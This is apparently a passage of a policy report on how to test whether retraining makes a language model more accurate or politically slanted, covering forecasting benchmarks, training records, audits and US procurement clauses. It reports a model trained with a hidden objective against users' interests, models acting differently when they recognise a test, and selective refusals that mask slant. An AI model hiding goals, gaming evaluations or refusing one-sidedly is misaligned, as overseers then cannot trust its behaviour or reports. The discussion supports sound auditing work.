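Models look much weaker at forecasting without the news. In the September 2026 study by Li and colleagues, six older models saw only the wording of 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting site. On questions that resolved after 30 June 2025, which the study counts as later than the models' training data, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Someone who gave every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.216.

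Claude Sonnet 4.6's forecasts were not significantly better or worse than Sonnet 4.5's, and Opus 4.6's were slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1's, by 0.009. These results are weak evidence of how well current models can forecast with a good set of articles. But they show that an upgrade does not always improve a model's forecasts, so a developer who says that retraining did so should publish the paired scores. Only 64 of the questions in the later period concerned politics, far too few to measure a modest slant.

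### How many questions the test needs

Even a perfectly calibrated model will seem slanted on a small sample, because more of one side's claims may happen to come true. Evaluators therefore need enough questions to distinguish a slant from luck. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a slant that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of questions needed on each side is then

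n = 2 × v × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ²

where δ is the slant to detect and v is the variance of the model's signed errors, p − y, on each side. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

Suppose 60% of the claims on each side are true and the model gives every claim on a side the same probability. Then v is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. To detect a five-point slant, evaluators need 2 × 0.24 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,500 resolved questions per side. With 64 questions split evenly between the sides, they could reliably detect only a slant of about 34 points or more.

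Testing a better forecaster takes fewer questions because its errors vary less. When the slant is small, v is close to the Brier score. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.12 on Lu's political questions, which would halve the number of questions needed.

| Slant to detect | Questions per side if v = 0.24 | Questions per side if v = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,500 | about 750 |
| 10 points | about 380 | about 190 |
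| 20 points | about 95 | about 50 |

Evaluators need far fewer questions to measure the *change* in slant, because it doesn't depend on the outcomes. A few dozen may be enough to show that retraining shifted a model's forecasts five points toward side B. But evaluators again need about 1,500 questions per side to tell whether that shift removed a five-point slant toward side A or created one toward side B.

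The overall Brier score is even less sensitive. A model can have a five-point slant because its forecasts are 2.5 points too high for A's claims and 2.5 points too low for B's. Removing that slant improves the Brier score by 0.025², or about 0.0006. Under the same assumptions, detecting an improvement this small would take about 6,000 questions per side. An unchanged Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a model's slant stayed the same.

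All these figures assume that the outcomes are independent, that the two sides have equal numbers of questions, and that the tags are right. Political outcomes are often far from independent. According to *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026), forecasters and betting markets gave the Democrats an 84% to 98% chance of winning the House before the 2026 midterms. The Democrats won roughly 255 to 260 of the 435 seats, and one national swing helped to settle many of those races at once.

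If m questions depend on the same event, and their errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, they carry as much information as

m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 races are worth about seven independent questions, and 435 races are worth fewer than ten. Adding more races from the same election hardly helps. A surprise swing to the Democrats also makes their claims come true more often than expected and Republican claims less often, and both effects push the measured slant in the same direction.

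A model that overrated the Democrats could therefore have looked well calibrated after November 2026, and one that overrated the Republicans could have looked well calibrated after November 2024. Evaluators should spread their questions over several countries, years and subjects. When they calculate the margin of error, they should treat all the questions about one election as a group. In a two-candidate race, they should also count "Will the Democrat win?" and "Will the Republican win?" as one question, since one answer determines the other.

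### Evidence of partisan skew in forecasts

No published study seems to have measured a model's slant on a set of resolved political events labelled by political side. The closest direct evidence comes from predictions of opinion polls. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used answers that other researchers had collected from models almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The models had to predict what percentage of voters would tell exit pollsters they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Parikh and colleagues compared these predictions with five polls taken between July and October.

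All nine models in the Harris comparison overestimated her favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. Internet access did not reliably reduce the error. The errors for Trump were smaller, about 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on the model and the poll. The comparison with Trump makes this look like a tilt toward Harris, since a model that overrated every politician equally would have no slant.

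The comparison isn't exact, because exit polls cover people who voted, whereas some of the five polls covered all adults. That difference is unlikely to explain predictions above 80%. Favourability is also a percentage rather than a yes-or-no event, so the study can't show whether the models would have overrated Harris's chance of winning. The models are also now more than two years old.

*LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) comes closer to forecasting an event. Its models generally favoured Democratic candidates in swing states but showed no such bias in states where one party was sure to win. We expect a preference to show most where the evidence is least decisive, so an evaluator who asked mainly about safe states could miss a real slant. The models did favour Trump when predicting the 2016 election, probably because their training text included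 the result.

Data for a better study is accumulating. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from three AI forecasting companies alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Evaluators could tag such questions by political side and calculate each forecaster's slant as the questions resolve. This would not isolate the effect of retraining, because it would compare whole forecasting systems instead of two checkpoints of one model.

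### Remembered outcomes and borrowed prices

A model may know the outcome of a question that resolved before its training ended. Li and colleagues meant to exclude such questions, but according to their table, Sonnet 4.6's training data ends in January 2026, seven months after the date from which they counted questions as new, so the model could have seen some of the answers. It scored no better than Sonnet 4.5, so memory probably didn't help it much, but retraining a model on election results could easily produce a large gain without improving its judgement.

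Asking only about future events solves this problem but leaves a smaller one. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, points out in its own evaluations that a model with more recent training data has more information about current news and can search for what matters, even if the data includes none of the outcomes. Giving both checkpoints the same articles narrows the gap. Uncontested control questions, such as those about sport and weather, help measure what remains of it, since more recent knowledge should improve those forecasts too.

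Copied market odds are harder to deal with. On ForecastBench's market questions, the prompt can include the market's own probability (its price) from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculates how much this raises scores. On an index where answering 50% to everything earns 50 points, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

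A forecast copied from market odds is not evidence of the model's politics. A developer could steer a model's beliefs by any amount and train it to repeat market odds whenever they were available. The model would then pass the test with a good Brier score and almost no measured slant.

Wheeler (2026) describes an informal test in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*. Two weeks before the midterms, ten chatbots that had read the polls and betting markets all predicted that the Democrats would win the Senate. When Wheeler took those sources away, six predicted that the Republicans would keep it. This shows that shared sources can completely hide differences between models. The six predictions don't necessarily show a Republican bias, because a chatbot without recent polls may assume that little has changed.

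Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots in FutureEval to prevent copying. An evaluator comparing checkpoints should likewise remove odds, and published forecasts based on them, from the articles. Because a chatbot with search can look up the odds, evaluators can also run the test with them included. That version measures the forecasts users are likely to get, while the version without odds is better for detecting what retraining did.

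### Good forecasts beside slanted prose

A model might give accurate probabilities when asked for a number and still write answers that favour one party. People usually ask a chatbot questions such as whether a policy is working, and few ask for a percentage. The reply may emphasise evidence selectively or rely on an estimate that differs from the probability the model would state if asked.

Lu found that the form of a request can change a model's forecasts substantially. Given the same news articles, o3 had a Brier score of 0.135 when asked directly and 0.199 when asked to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the result (lower is better). The difference wasn't political, but it shows that accuracy in one format may not carry over to another. A developer could train a model to forecast carefully whenever a prompt mentions a probability but leave its ordinary answers slanted.

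*Directional Hallucinations* (2026) similarly found that, when answering questions about news articles, models invented details at roughly similar rates whether the source was left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The invented details leaned left even when the source leaned right. Reducing the number of errors would not by itself have removed that leftward lean.

A model with sound probabilities has at least not absorbed false expectations about politics, but a forecasting test can miss slant in its ordinary answers. To check for this, evaluators could ask each checkpoint an ordinary question on the same subject, such as "Is this tariff likely to raise prices?", and have raters convert the answer into a probability without seeing the model's numerical forecast. If the answers imply 80% where the stated forecast is 60%, and the gap usually favours the same side, the model's prose is slanted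 even if its forecasts are sound.

Refusals can hide a slant too. In 2024, models typically refused to predict the election when researchers asked them directly, according to MIT CSAIL. In the data that Parikh and colleagues used, Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict Harris's favourability but answered the same question about Trump. Lu found that DeepSeek's models left nine questions about China and Taiwan unanswered when used through the company's own service. ForecastBench fills in missing forecasts with 50%, which keeps a model from gaining by skipping hard questions. Evaluators comparing checkpoints should also report how many questions each checkpoint declined on each side.

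### Questions that never resolve

Many political arguments are about what a policy causes, and no single event settles them. Alexander distinguishes two kinds of question that ordinary forecasts leave out. One is conditional, such as how likely an economic downturn is if the Democrats win an election. The other is causal, such as whether their winning would cause one. The answers can differ because a bad economy might both help the Democrats win and continue afterwards.

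Conditional questions resolve only if the condition comes true. An evaluator who asks what will happen if a state raises its minimum wage, and what will happen if it doesn't, can score only one of the answers. AI systems were also significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote. Nobody can observe the answer to a causal question about a single election. The institute is trying to study causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. Researchers can use the game to test whether a model reasons well about causes, but not whether it favours Democrats or Republicans, because neither party is in the game.

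Some questions that do resolve come close to what people argue about:

- *Forthcoming official statistics.* Before a state's higher minimum wage takes effect, evaluators can ask what teenage employment will be a year later. The figure won't prove what the wage did, but a model that expects large job losses should predict a lower number than one that expects none. ForecastBench already generates questions from economic data by program, so evaluators could produce them in large numbers.
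- *Replications.* When researchers are about to repeat a well-known study of, say, policing or prejudice, a model can predict whether they will get the same result. Economists have run betting markets on such questions, including one in research that Li and colleagues cite.
- *Trial results.* If a city gives cash to randomly chosen families, a model can predict the effect on employment before the researchers publish it. Random assignment makes the result a good estimate of what the cash caused, so this comes closest to scoring a causal belief.

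Replications and trials are slow, and too few cover contested subjects to supply hundreds of questions per side. Researchers also choose which studies to repeat, so the outcomes may not be typical of research in the field.

Published research can serve as an answer key immediately, so a test can include far more causal questions than if an evaluator had to wait for results. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) compares models' answers with the direction of effects reported in peer-reviewed economics, for instance whether a policy raised or lowered an outcome. But a model may have read the papers, and a critic who thinks economics journals lean one way will reject the answer key. Factual benchmarks have both problems. Using results that appear after the model was trained completely avoids the problem of the model having read them.

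Forecasting accuracy doesn't measure how a model answers value questions, so a model can have a perfect record of predicting elections, prices and trials while retraining moves its values in any direction.

### Training a model on resolved questions

A developer can also train a model on resolved questions. The model forecasts an event, and a proper scoring rule calculates a reward from the forecast and the outcome. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

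Under such a rule, training pushes the model's probabilities for each group of claims it can tell apart toward the share of those claims that turn out to be true. If the model gives too high a probability to claims that side A would welcome, it loses reward on them until it stops. Nobody has to label the claims by side or decide what a balanced answer would look like.

Each question has only one outcome, so luck can reward a worse forecast. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of whether a die will show a six. The right forecast is about 17%, but if a six comes up, a model that said 100% gets the higher reward. The luck averages out over enough questions, but a small training set can train a model to make worse forecasts.

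Levy tested how much this matters with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, Levy rewarded a small model for giving the right number. In another, the model learned only from random "yes" or "no" outcomes, with the right number setting the probability, so a problem with the answer 70 had a 70% chance of counting as "yes". Two runs of this second version differed only in their random draws, but one did nearly as well as training on the right numbers and the other did little better than training with no useful signal.

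Levy then used market prices in place of outcomes. The training set was the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions, each with a short news summary. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up closer to the market's probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. This shows that training can teach a small model to imitate a market, but not that the model became more accurate about events, since Levy measured success against prices. If market prices overstate one party's chances, a model trained this way will learn to do the same.

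In other work from 2025, researchers trained models on Polymarket questions and, according to Li and colleagues, narrowed the gap with the best human forecasters without closing it. By July 2026, three systems from the company Torchcast led ForecastBench's preliminary ranking, which covers only questions generated from data. These systems use both commercial models and models that Torchcast trained, and the Forecasting Research Institute does not say how much the training contributed.

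A developer can still slant a model through the choice of training questions, even if the reward is based on actual outcomes. Suppose the training set comes mostly from the 2024 US election, when Republicans did well. Even with every outcome recorded correctly, the model will learn that claims that favor Republicans often come true, and it may overrate such claims in 2026. To catch this, evaluators should test the model on years and subjects left out of the training set, and ask the developer what share of the training claims favoring each party came true.

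Training on forecasts might also change a model's other political answers. Fulay and colleagues found that training reward models on nonpolitical facts shifted their political preferences, but nobody appears to have checked whether forecasting training has a similar effect. A developer could check with little effort by giving the same value questions and essay requests to the checkpoints from before and after training.

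## Third-party audits and access to training records

A developer can ask the checkpoints from before and after retraining the same questions about values in an afternoon, but the public then has to trust the developer's account of the result. A *third-party audit* is an examination of a model by a body that neither built it nor answers to its developer. This independence makes the findings easier to believe, but to learn what retraining did, the auditor also needs access to more than the public chatbot and a chance to compare the two checkpoints.

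Most tests so far have lacked an independent tester, a comparison of checkpoints, or both. The New York Times was independent of xAI when it replayed Grok's old prompts, but it compared sets of instructions rather than checkpoints. Newspapers that test several companies' chatbots usually see only the current versions. xAI can compare any two checkpoints of Grok, but it chooses its own tests and stopped reporting the one on political bias.

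### What each level of access can show

| Access | What it can show about a retraining | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | What users get today | Whether retraining, a system prompt or a filter produced it |
| API, with the auditor's own system prompt | Whether the model leans without the company's usual instructions | Whether the previous checkpoint leaned the same way |
| Old and new checkpoints | How far the answers moved, and whether they moved closer to known outcomes | What the developer trained the model to do |
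| Training data and reward rules | What the developer rewarded | Side effects that nobody planned |
| Weights of both checkpoints | The same as access to both checkpoints, but the developer can't watch the tests or alter the model between them | Why the answers moved, unless the auditor also has the training data |

An auditor with the old weights and the training data could repeat the retraining without the political examples. Questioning the model can't replace this experiment. If the new model is still more accurate but its political answers no longer shift, the political examples caused the shift. If the shift remains, it is probably a side effect of other training, like the lean that Fulay and colleagues produced by training models on nonpolitical facts. Repeating the post-training of a large model is expensive, so an auditor might have to try this on a smaller model from the same family.

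An exercise Anthropic reported in 2025 suggests how much access matters. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to give the kinds of answers that reward models were supposed to favour, even when users would not want them. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not. One team's failure is weak evidence, since that team may have been unlucky or less skilled, and the objective had nothing to do with politics. But searching the training data was one of the methods that worked, and a team with only API access can't do that.

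Access can also change an auditor's opinion of what a developer has published. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but examples withheld from the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review did not concern political answers, but the same thing could easily happen with a retraining if a developer published only the corrections that went well.

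### Why the training record is strong evidence

The *training record* consists of the examples a developer trained on, the rules it used to reward answers, and the instructions it gave to raters. Two developers' models can give similar answers even when their training records are very different.

Take a group of claims that conservatives would welcome, and suppose the evidence makes each one 60% likely. The old checkpoint gives them 40%. One developer has the model forecast the claims, waits for the outcomes and uses the Brier score as a penalty. Another writes answers that express 80% confidence and penalises the model for departing from them. If p is the model's probability, the expected penalties are

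- for accuracy: 0.24 + (p − 0.6)²
- for agreement: (p − 0.8)²

The first penalty is lowest at 60%, which is how often the claims prove true, and the second is lowest at 80%, which the developer chose. Both penalties push the model up from 40%, so if training stops when the model reaches 55%, the two checkpoints look the same. An auditor could not tell from their answers to these claims which developer was rewarding accuracy.

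An auditor who sees only the answers needs a great many questions with known outcomes to detect a small slant, even after the answers have diverged. Reading the reward rule, which may be a short program or a few pages of instructions, shows where the target came from.

The training record is also harder to fake than a benchmark score, because it has to be consistent with the model the developer released. An auditor who has the old checkpoint can check the record by rerunning the training. The result won't match the new checkpoint exactly because of random variation, but if the rerun doesn't reproduce the political shift at all, something is probably missing from the record.

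A developer can keep accurate records and still steer a model's opinions, for instance by training it on a one-sided selection of resolved questions. If the developer trains on answers written by another model, any slant may come from that model and its training, which the records don't cover. Much of post-training also concerns essays, advice and value questions, which have no outcomes to score against, so the reward has to come from somebody's judgement. The records can at least show whose judgement it was. Anyone with the anchor answers that Phan and colleagues used, for example, could check whether one was more extreme than the other.

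### Political content in public training data

Few developers publish their training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues studied three model families whose training data is public (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They drew large samples of English documents and had two language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Documents with no political content counted as neutral.

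| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, first pass | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, later and more filtered text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, first pass | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, first pass | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 post-training, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 post-training, preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

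The post-training data contained less political text than the pretraining data, but its political text was much more lopsided, with more left-leaning than right-leaning material. The true imbalance may be even larger, because when the method was tested on news articles that people had already labelled, it recognised only 59% of the left-leaning articles, compared with 75% of the right-leaning ones.

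Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' opinions. They gave the models 239 statements from European voting guides, each in 72 versions, and grouped the answers into eight policy areas, such as migration and social welfare. They also measured how often documents in the training data supported or opposed each policy. The correlation between the two measures averaged 0.88.

That number is limited evidence that models absorb their politics from their own training data, because each correlation rests on only eight policy areas. The four bodies of first-pass text also agreed closely with each other (average correlation 0.96), so a model's opinions would probably match another model's training text about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues call the link an association, not a cause.

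OLMo 3's opinions already leaned left before post-training, so the lopsided post-training data does not seem to have been what first pushed them that way. The correlation between its opinions and that data rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after post-training. This comparison is rough because models without post-training follow instructions poorly and answer opinion questions erratically.

Counting left- and right-leaning documents also can't show whether retraining made a model more accurate, because a document of either leaning may be accurate or inaccurate. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what the data contains, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to it. They don't recommend equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents.

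For an auditor, the most useful finding from Ceron and colleagues may be that little of the post-training data is political. They processed the whole set of preferred answers and classed 5,146 of its 223,736 English texts as left- or right-leaning. Five people each reading 100 texts a day could tag those by side and check their factual claims in about two weeks. Nobody could do that for the roughly four terabytes of OLMo 3's initial training text. Reading the political examples is worth the effort even if they make up only 2% of the data, since Phan and colleagues shifted a model's policy preferences with just 1,000 prompts.

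### What US agencies ask developers to disclose

American rules on buying AI ask for much less than a training record. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply it in a memorandum known as M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The order has two principles for the language models that agencies buy:

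- *Truth-seeking*. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality*. A model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

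The first principle comes close to requiring calibration, but neither the order nor the memorandum gives a way to measure it. The second depends on intent, which an auditor can't establish from the model's answers alone and would naturally look for in training records. The exception at the end also seems to permit a slant that the developer discloses. That is defensible, because users can allow for a bias they know about.

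Vought requires agencies to request at least an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles from every vendor. An agency that wants more can ask for "enhanced" transparency. This can include details of training steps that affect factual accuracy, the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests with paired prompts, and tools for comparing models. Where practicable, agencies should avoid forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the office extends it.

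The Pentagon followed on 20 October 2026 with three templates, which Harper (2026) describes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. One helps officials choose which disclosures to require, another lists what vendors should submit, and the third supplies contract wording. Officials can adapt all three to each purchase's risk. The templates make it easier to ask for the documents in Vought's memorandum, but the reported guidance doesn't add an independent test.

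A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines a neutral system by its effect, as one that "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Contractors must test for bias, check every year that the system still complies, and give advance notice of important changes to training data that they know of and can disclose. If they ran the same tests each year, the department could see whether a model's answers had changed. But it is unclear who writes the tests, because the clause calls them "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites".

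Its definition of neutrality could also penalise accuracy. The clause forbids default answers that "disadvantage" a party, and correcting a false claim disadvantages the party that spread it.

None of these documents would let an agency distinguish better calibration from steering. Even with everything on the enhanced list, an agency could still lack accuracy figures for contested claims, side tags and scores for the previous checkpoint. The paired-prompt results would come from the vendor and would not measure accuracy. The most promising item is the account of training that affects factual accuracy. If an agency asked specifically for the reward rules and the political examples, it would have the start of a training record.

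### The government's own tests

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, circulated the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in March. The draft gave the government the right to run automated tests on models at any time with its own benchmarks and without having to show them to anyone.

The provision in the draft best suited to studying a retraining would have required contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions of a model side by side before replacing the old one. The overlap would have lasted 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. A revised draft in June kept a period of access to both, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*.

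Thirty days of access to both checkpoints is long enough to collect their forecasts for later scoring, but it doesn't allow for tests that people think of afterwards. If a critic notices a suspicious answer from the new model in the sixth week, nobody can ask the old model the same question.

The June draft also came closest to explicitly banning steering. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes a rule against intentionally embedding partisan judgements through "training data selection, fine-tuning", system prompts or other methods. But the draft exempted contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes. A developer could have called its choice of training data a trade secret, leaving the government little means of enforcing the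 ban.

GSA's final clause, issued at the end of September 2026, drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to have a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The government may still test for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend use of a model at any time.

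The contractor must also report, within seven days, any important change that makes a model's answers more biased or less truthful. An honest developer who discovered a mistake would report it, but one who steered a model and called the result "more truthful" would say there was nothing to report. A more useful rule would require contractors to report every retraining that changed political answers by more than a set amount, in either direction and whatever they thought of the change.

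One part of the clause may reward openness about training. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause defines a "fully open" model as one whose training data, code and weights are all available for public inspection. Prime contractors don't have to pass the clause's restrictions on foreign control down to such models, but this exemption doesn't cover models whose weights alone are public. The companies behind the leading American chatbots publish neither their models' training data nor their weights, so the exemption is unlikely to make their training records public.

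### The argument over undisclosed benchmarks

The June draft required the government to reveal its benchmarks only when it cited bias as grounds for acting against a contractor (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected strongly, arguing that companies can't build a product to specifications they haven't seen (*Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment*, 2026). It also argued that nobody can guarantee the factual accuracy of a probabilistic model, that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too vague to turn into technical measures, and that many contractors only resell or build on models they have no power to change. BSA asked the government to use public,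 widely accepted benchmarks instead.

The complaints about vagueness and resellers are fair. The case for public benchmarks is weaker, because developers can easily train for them, as Phan and colleagues showed. The government has a good reason to keep the current questions on an accuracy test private.

GSA has no comparable reason to hide its method. It could publish how it selects questions, who tags them by side and how it scores the answers, then release each set of questions once it has finished using them. Contractors would know the standard in advance without knowing the questions, and outsiders could check afterwards whether the questions were fair.

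### A government with preferred answers

Civil-liberties groups worried more about the government's motives than about the cost of compliance. In April, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and its allies argued that the administration was using federal purchasing to influence how AI companies develop their models (EFF, 2026). In August, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other groups warned that vague principles and government-made benchmarks would let officials decide at their own discretion which models comply (EPIC, 2026). Developers might then change their models to suit whichever administration was in power.

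The administration has given them some grounds for concern. The executive order cites "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of an ideological dogma and gives none from the right. GSA's March draft repeated the example, though the June version dropped it. The president also has a personal interest in some answers, notably those about fraud in the 2020 election. The government's own chatbot stopped discussing that topic a day after its launch.

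A government can influence developers even with a fair test if it keeps the test secret. When a company knows which answers officials dislike but not what the benchmark contains, its safest course is to move its model toward the answers officials seem to want. Publishing the method would reduce this pressure, because the company could see that accurate answers would pass.

But a government that buys a model for public services is entitled to check whether it is slanted, and would be negligent not to. It can write access into its contracts, which a newspaper can't do. Control of the government also passes between parties, so a party that builds an unfair test has to expect its opponents to inherit it. Even critics of the clause accept part of this. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, says that people do want models evaluated for bias, but objects to the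 phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which "could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less room for political misuse than the drafts, though still some.

A government with preferred answers can run a sound test, but nobody should take its result on trust. A convincing test would include many claims whose true answers embarrass the administration, and political opponents would choose some of them. If officials then reported that retraining had made a model more accurate on those claims as well as on the ones they liked, the finding would be more credible because part of it went against their interests. A secret test that favoured the administration's friends would provide very little evidence.

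### The evaluation of DeepSeek

The US government has already audited one company's models for viewpoint. In 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation mostly covered ability and security, but the center also counted how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American models in the comparison.

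This way of scoring has an advantage over most tests of political lean. A model loses marks only for saying something inaccurate or misleading that Beijing would like. The score therefore measures errors in a known direction, which is what an auditor needs to calculate slant.

It supplies only half of the calculation, though, because the centre counted only the errors that favour Beijing. A model trained to always contradict the Chinese government would score extremely well, even on subjects where the government is right. The comparison with American models shows that DeepSeek's repeated more of these narratives, but not whether the American models repeat more of Washington's.

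The obvious remedy is a second list, of equal length, of misleading narratives that American officials have promoted. An agency of the Commerce Department is poorly suited to write it, so the centre could ask researchers in a neutral country to do so. Evaluators could also use questions from both lists to compare DeepSeek-R1 with R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version.

### Payment, questions and retired checkpoints

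Private auditors also have a reason to be lenient, because a developer can hire a different auditor next year. This problem will soon become more pressing. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September. The accord pairs the auditors with internal safety teams, and an auditor can check safety controls without examining political accuracy. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Unless those standards or the auditors' contracts cover truthfulness, the auditors may well not check it.

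Companies could make auditors less financially dependent on them by paying into a common fund that assigns the auditors. They could also let auditors publish without company approval. This would matter more than the source of the money, because independent funding does little good if the company can suppress a bad report.

A developer that doesn't pay for an audit can still shape it by deciding which topics are in scope, and so can a wealthy donor with political aims. The precautions for writing an answer key also apply to choosing the audit's questions.

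A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Paired prompts are easy to recognise because their wording is regular, and a developer can often identify an auditor's account. Auditors can guard against this by taking questions from real conversations, with the users' permission, and sending them through ordinary accounts. They can then compare the answers with those to standard test prompts on the same subjects. If retraining made the model more balanced on the test prompts but not on the ordinary questions, the developer has probably trained it for the test. Auditors who have the weights can keep the developer from seeing the questions, but the model may still recognise them.

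Developers retire old models, and nobody can audit a retraining once the earlier checkpoint is gone. When a developer releases a new checkpoint, it could deposit the previous one with an outside body, along with the system prompt used with it. If the developer fears theft of the weights, it could keep the checkpoint and publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the weights. An auditor who gained access years later could then confirm that the file had not changed. The developer should publish the fingerprint while the model is still in use, so that auditors can also check that the file gives the same answers as the public version.
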